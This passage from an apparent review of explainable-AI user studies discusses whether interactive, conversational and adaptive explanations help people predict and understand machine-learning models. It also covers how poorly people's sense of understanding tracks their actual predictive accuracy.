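Half the participants read a written report containing all the explanations at once. The others got the same kinds of explanation by choosing questions from a list and reading the answers in a chat window. They could ask which features mattered most or least, how strongly each counted, what would reverse the prediction, what would keep it the same, what would happen if one feature changed, and how a feature's values were distributed in the data.

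The two groups did about equally well in the first phase, but in the last phase those who had asked questions did better than those who had read the report (*U* = 1,003, *p* = 0.004). *U*, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other, implies that a randomly chosen person who asked questions would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. The *p*-value appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

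This comparison includes only 107 of the 200 participants, 53 who asked questions and 54 who read the report. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who did not finish, rushed or failed attention checks, which is common in online research. They also excluded anyone who justified a final prediction by citing "work-life balance", a meaningless feature that they added to the data and the explanations always ranked as least important. Some of those people were probably not paying attention. Others may have paid attention and still formed a false belief about the model, and a study of mental models ought to include them.

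The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions during the second phase, in their confidence or in how well they felt they understood the model. An advantage appeared only in the final test, which depended more on what participants had retained. In the second phase, they made each prediction immediately after reading about a very similar person, so readers of the report could do well without remembering much. Mindlin and colleagues observe that readers of the report often kept their original predictions, and in that group, people who started with a high score tended to finish with one.

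Participants made a prediction after every explanation in the second phase, so the study could have tracked how their accuracy changed over time. Mindlin and colleagues report only the comparison between groups, which shows that accuracy ended higher with questions.

### What the best learners asked

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 question-askers who improved most with 15 who did not improve or got worse. The best learners asked more questions. They were especially likely to ask what would happen if a single feature changed, and somewhat more likely to ask about the range of a feature's values. They typically began by asking which features mattered most and then explored those features one at a time. The weakest learners more often went straight to a single feature and stopped sooner.

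A loan officer could easily follow this order by first asking which features influenced the rejection, and then asking what the decision would have been with a higher income or without the loans. But the comparison doesn't prove that the order helps, since more curious or careful people might both ask better questions and learn more. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them. Both the best and the weakest learners rated answers about changing a single feature as least useful.

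At least 15 of the 53 people who asked questions (28%) did not improve. The share could well be higher among ordinary users, because asking questions was the more successful method and Mindlin and colleagues had excluded the least attentive people.

The researchers had also made the task easier after a trial run with 80 computer science students. The trial used medical records full of numbers, and the students struggled to remember thresholds that changed from case to case. They also had trouble applying what they had learned to randomly chosen cases, so the main study used slight variations of cases participants had already seen. This was sensible for comparing two interfaces, but convergence requires accuracy on the cases users will actually meet. Loan applications, for example, are full of numbers, and a new applicant seldom differs only slightly from an earlier one.

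### Free conversation

A language model lets users ask any question instead of choosing from a list. In a preliminary study of 42 people, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that this freedom is an advantage. Participants worked with a model that predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. On-screen curves showed how temperature, wind speed and other features affected each prediction. The researchers had trained the model on too little data so that it would make noticeable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

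Some participants could discuss the curves with a language model, and the rest had a fixed set of questions and answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, everyone lost access to this help and took the same tests:

| Measure | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |
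| Average error when predicting rentals | 101 bicycles | 98 bicycles | 121 for the model itself |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect this to change much with a larger sample, but 42 people are too few to be sure. Based on their figures, the true effect of conversation on questions about how the model works could plausibly range from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 15.

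Conversation may have made little difference because participants engaged only modestly with either kind of help, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The curves also explained much of the model on their own, which they would not do for a large neural network.

Both groups predicted bicycle rentals better than the model did, but this is weak evidence that they understood it. They could use what they already knew about cycling to correct a prediction that strong wind attracts customers. The questions about the model are a better measure, and both groups got half or more of them wrong after more than an hour. Kruschel and colleagues tested people only at the end, so participants may have improved steadily or stopped improving after the first few cases.

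Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, report a much larger benefit, but for a different skill. Their chatbot, SimXAI, is a version of an older explanation chatbot, TalkToModel, in which a language model takes over interpreting users' questions and wording the replies. The underlying explanations are unchanged. Thirty people used both chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model and its data. They got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel, and needed about half as many messages per correct answer with SimXAI.

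The chatbots could supply all the answers, so the test measured how well people could get information out of them. Nobody had to predict the diabetes model's output for a new patient after the conversation ended, so it would take another test to show what people had learned about the model.

The result still matters for explanation sessions, because a chatbot that misreads questions can create contradictions of its own. SimXAI reduces this risk, but in a separate check, 6% to 9% of its replies were not fully supported by the explanation they were meant to convey. If these errors are independent, a user who asks ten questions has roughly an even chance of getting at least one such reply.

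### Dialogues about other subjects

Kim and colleagues propose language models that teach people about the models themselves. Such a model must track what its user understands and adjust to it. Two studies tested this skill on topics other than AI systems.

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had people talk to Llama 3.1 for up to 15 minutes about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. For some participants, the researchers told the model just to explain the topic, and for others they told it to keep checking what the person understood and adapt its explanations. The analysis covers 277 people.

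With the additional instructions, the model asked more questions, gave shorter answers and received higher ratings for involving the user. But participants' scores did not differ significantly from those of participants who had talked to the model with the simple instructions. They answered 74.6% of factual questions correctly, compared with 75.1%, and 69.5% of questions that required them to apply their knowledge, compared with 67.0%.

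The additional instructions may have affected people differently, even though the averages were similar. With them, fewer participants got a middling score on the factual questions, and more did either very well or badly. The model also adapted inconsistently. In the 14 conversations where someone indicated that they had not understood, its next explanations of sleep and black holes were easier to read on one standard measure, but its explanations of Quarto were 38% harder. Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and current ones may well adapt better.

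Fichtel and colleagues tested factual knowledge only after the conversation, to avoid revealing what the test would cover. With no earlier test for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much anyone learned, let alone whether learning continued from one exchange to the next.

A more specialised program had some success. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations* describes an automatic explainer that continually estimates the listener's knowledge, expertise, mental load, attention and willingness to take part. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) tested it on 199 people learning Quarto. One group received a fixed explanation and could not respond, a second had an explainer that tracked only their knowledge, and a third had the full version.

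People taught by the full version understood the game significantly better than those who received the fixed explanation, both in general (*p* = 0.028) and on harder questions (*p* = 0.036). The version that tracked only knowledge fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether tracking attention and mental load adds anything. The adaptive explanations were also much longer (about 147 turns compared with 80), so some of the benefit may have come from repetition and examples.

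These results suggest that adaptive sessions might also help users understand AI systems, but Quarto is easier to explain because it has a short list of rules and the explainer knows all of them. A language model may be unable to report accurately why it gave an answer, and adapting a false explanation to the listener makes it easier to believe.

### Feeling that one understands

People often can't tell how much they have learned. In Fichtel and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from about 2.5 to 3.8 out of 5, whichever instructions the model had received. The increase may reflect real learning, but the study did not test participants' knowledge beforehand, so there is no measured gain to compare it with.

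Baer and colleagues compared how well participants felt they understood an AI system with how well they could predict it. Among participants with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked. In the groups where only 70% or 55% of the highlight was in the right place, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the system much better than by guessing. When the explanations were fully correct, people who felt they understood tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the question asked. With faulty explanations, this link mostly disappeared, so users' sense of understanding was least informative when a warning would have been most useful.

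People can also understand more without feeling that they do. In Mindlin and colleagues' study, participants who asked questions predicted the model better than those who read the report, but did not feel that they understood it better. The adaptive explainer likewise improved people's knowledge of Quarto but not their sense of understanding it, and they found the fixed explanation more consistent and better organised. This may be because working through questions and corrections feels less tidy than reading a finished account.

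A provider that chooses an explanation method by user preference could therefore choose the less effective one. Satisfaction is also an even worse guide to when a session should end, since a user with good explanations may not realise she could stop.

### Weeks of use

All of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a little over an hour. People who work with a system every day have much longer to correct their mistakes, but longer studies mostly did not measure users' predictions.

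An early field study suggests that some beliefs change more easily than others. For *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues spent six weeks interviewing eight office workers about a system that estimated whether their managers were free to be interrupted, and compared the workers' beliefs with how the system actually worked. By the end, the workers had discarded some misconceptions about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed much the same. This looks similar to how the loan officer adds exceptions to her rule about incomes below $3,000 but never doubts that the system has a fixed cut-off.

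Kulesza and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2012 with an internet radio station. Participants quickly formed sound mental models of how it worked, and those whose models improved most had more success getting it to play what they wanted. But the researchers had taught half of the participants how the program reasoned, so the study is better evidence that instruction helps than that users can work out a system from successive cases. In a related 2013 study, the same group found that complete explanations improved people's mental models more than sound ones did. This fits Jacovi and colleagues' view that missing information causes much of the trouble.

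Explanations can also correct beliefs that start out badly wrong. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which people played a version of the video game StarCraft II with AI helpers. The researchers examined the players' mental models when they played alone, when they had a helper without explanations, and after they received explanations. Some of the early mental models were "impressively wrong", but they improved after the explanations, as did the players' results. There was no evidence of a significant improvement from using the helper without explanations. Three measurements are too few to show whether the players had finished learning.

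More recent studies of repeated use have recorded people's impressions. In *Not Just Novelty* (2024), 12 people used a customisable AI workflow for a total of 120 sessions. Once they were used to it, they called it a "collaborator" or "content generator" slightly more often and a "tool" slightly less often, but none of these shifts was significant. These labels are weak evidence of how accurate their mental models were, because a person could learn a great deal about what a system does and still describe it with the same word.

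Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) talked to a chatbot over several sessions and came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. They may have learned to use it better or only grown fond of it. A simulation test in each session would have helped distinguish these explanations.

No published study seems to have tracked how well people predict an AI system over weeks of ordinary use. A lender could collect this evidence quite cheaply by asking its loan officers to record a prediction before they see the system's decision. If ten officers each did this for 20 randomly chosen applications a week, the weekly estimate of their average accuracy would be within about six percentage points of the true figure. After three months, the lender would know whether its staff were still improving. Each officer would have made about 240 predictions, enough to show who had stopped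 learning and was still getting one application in four wrong.
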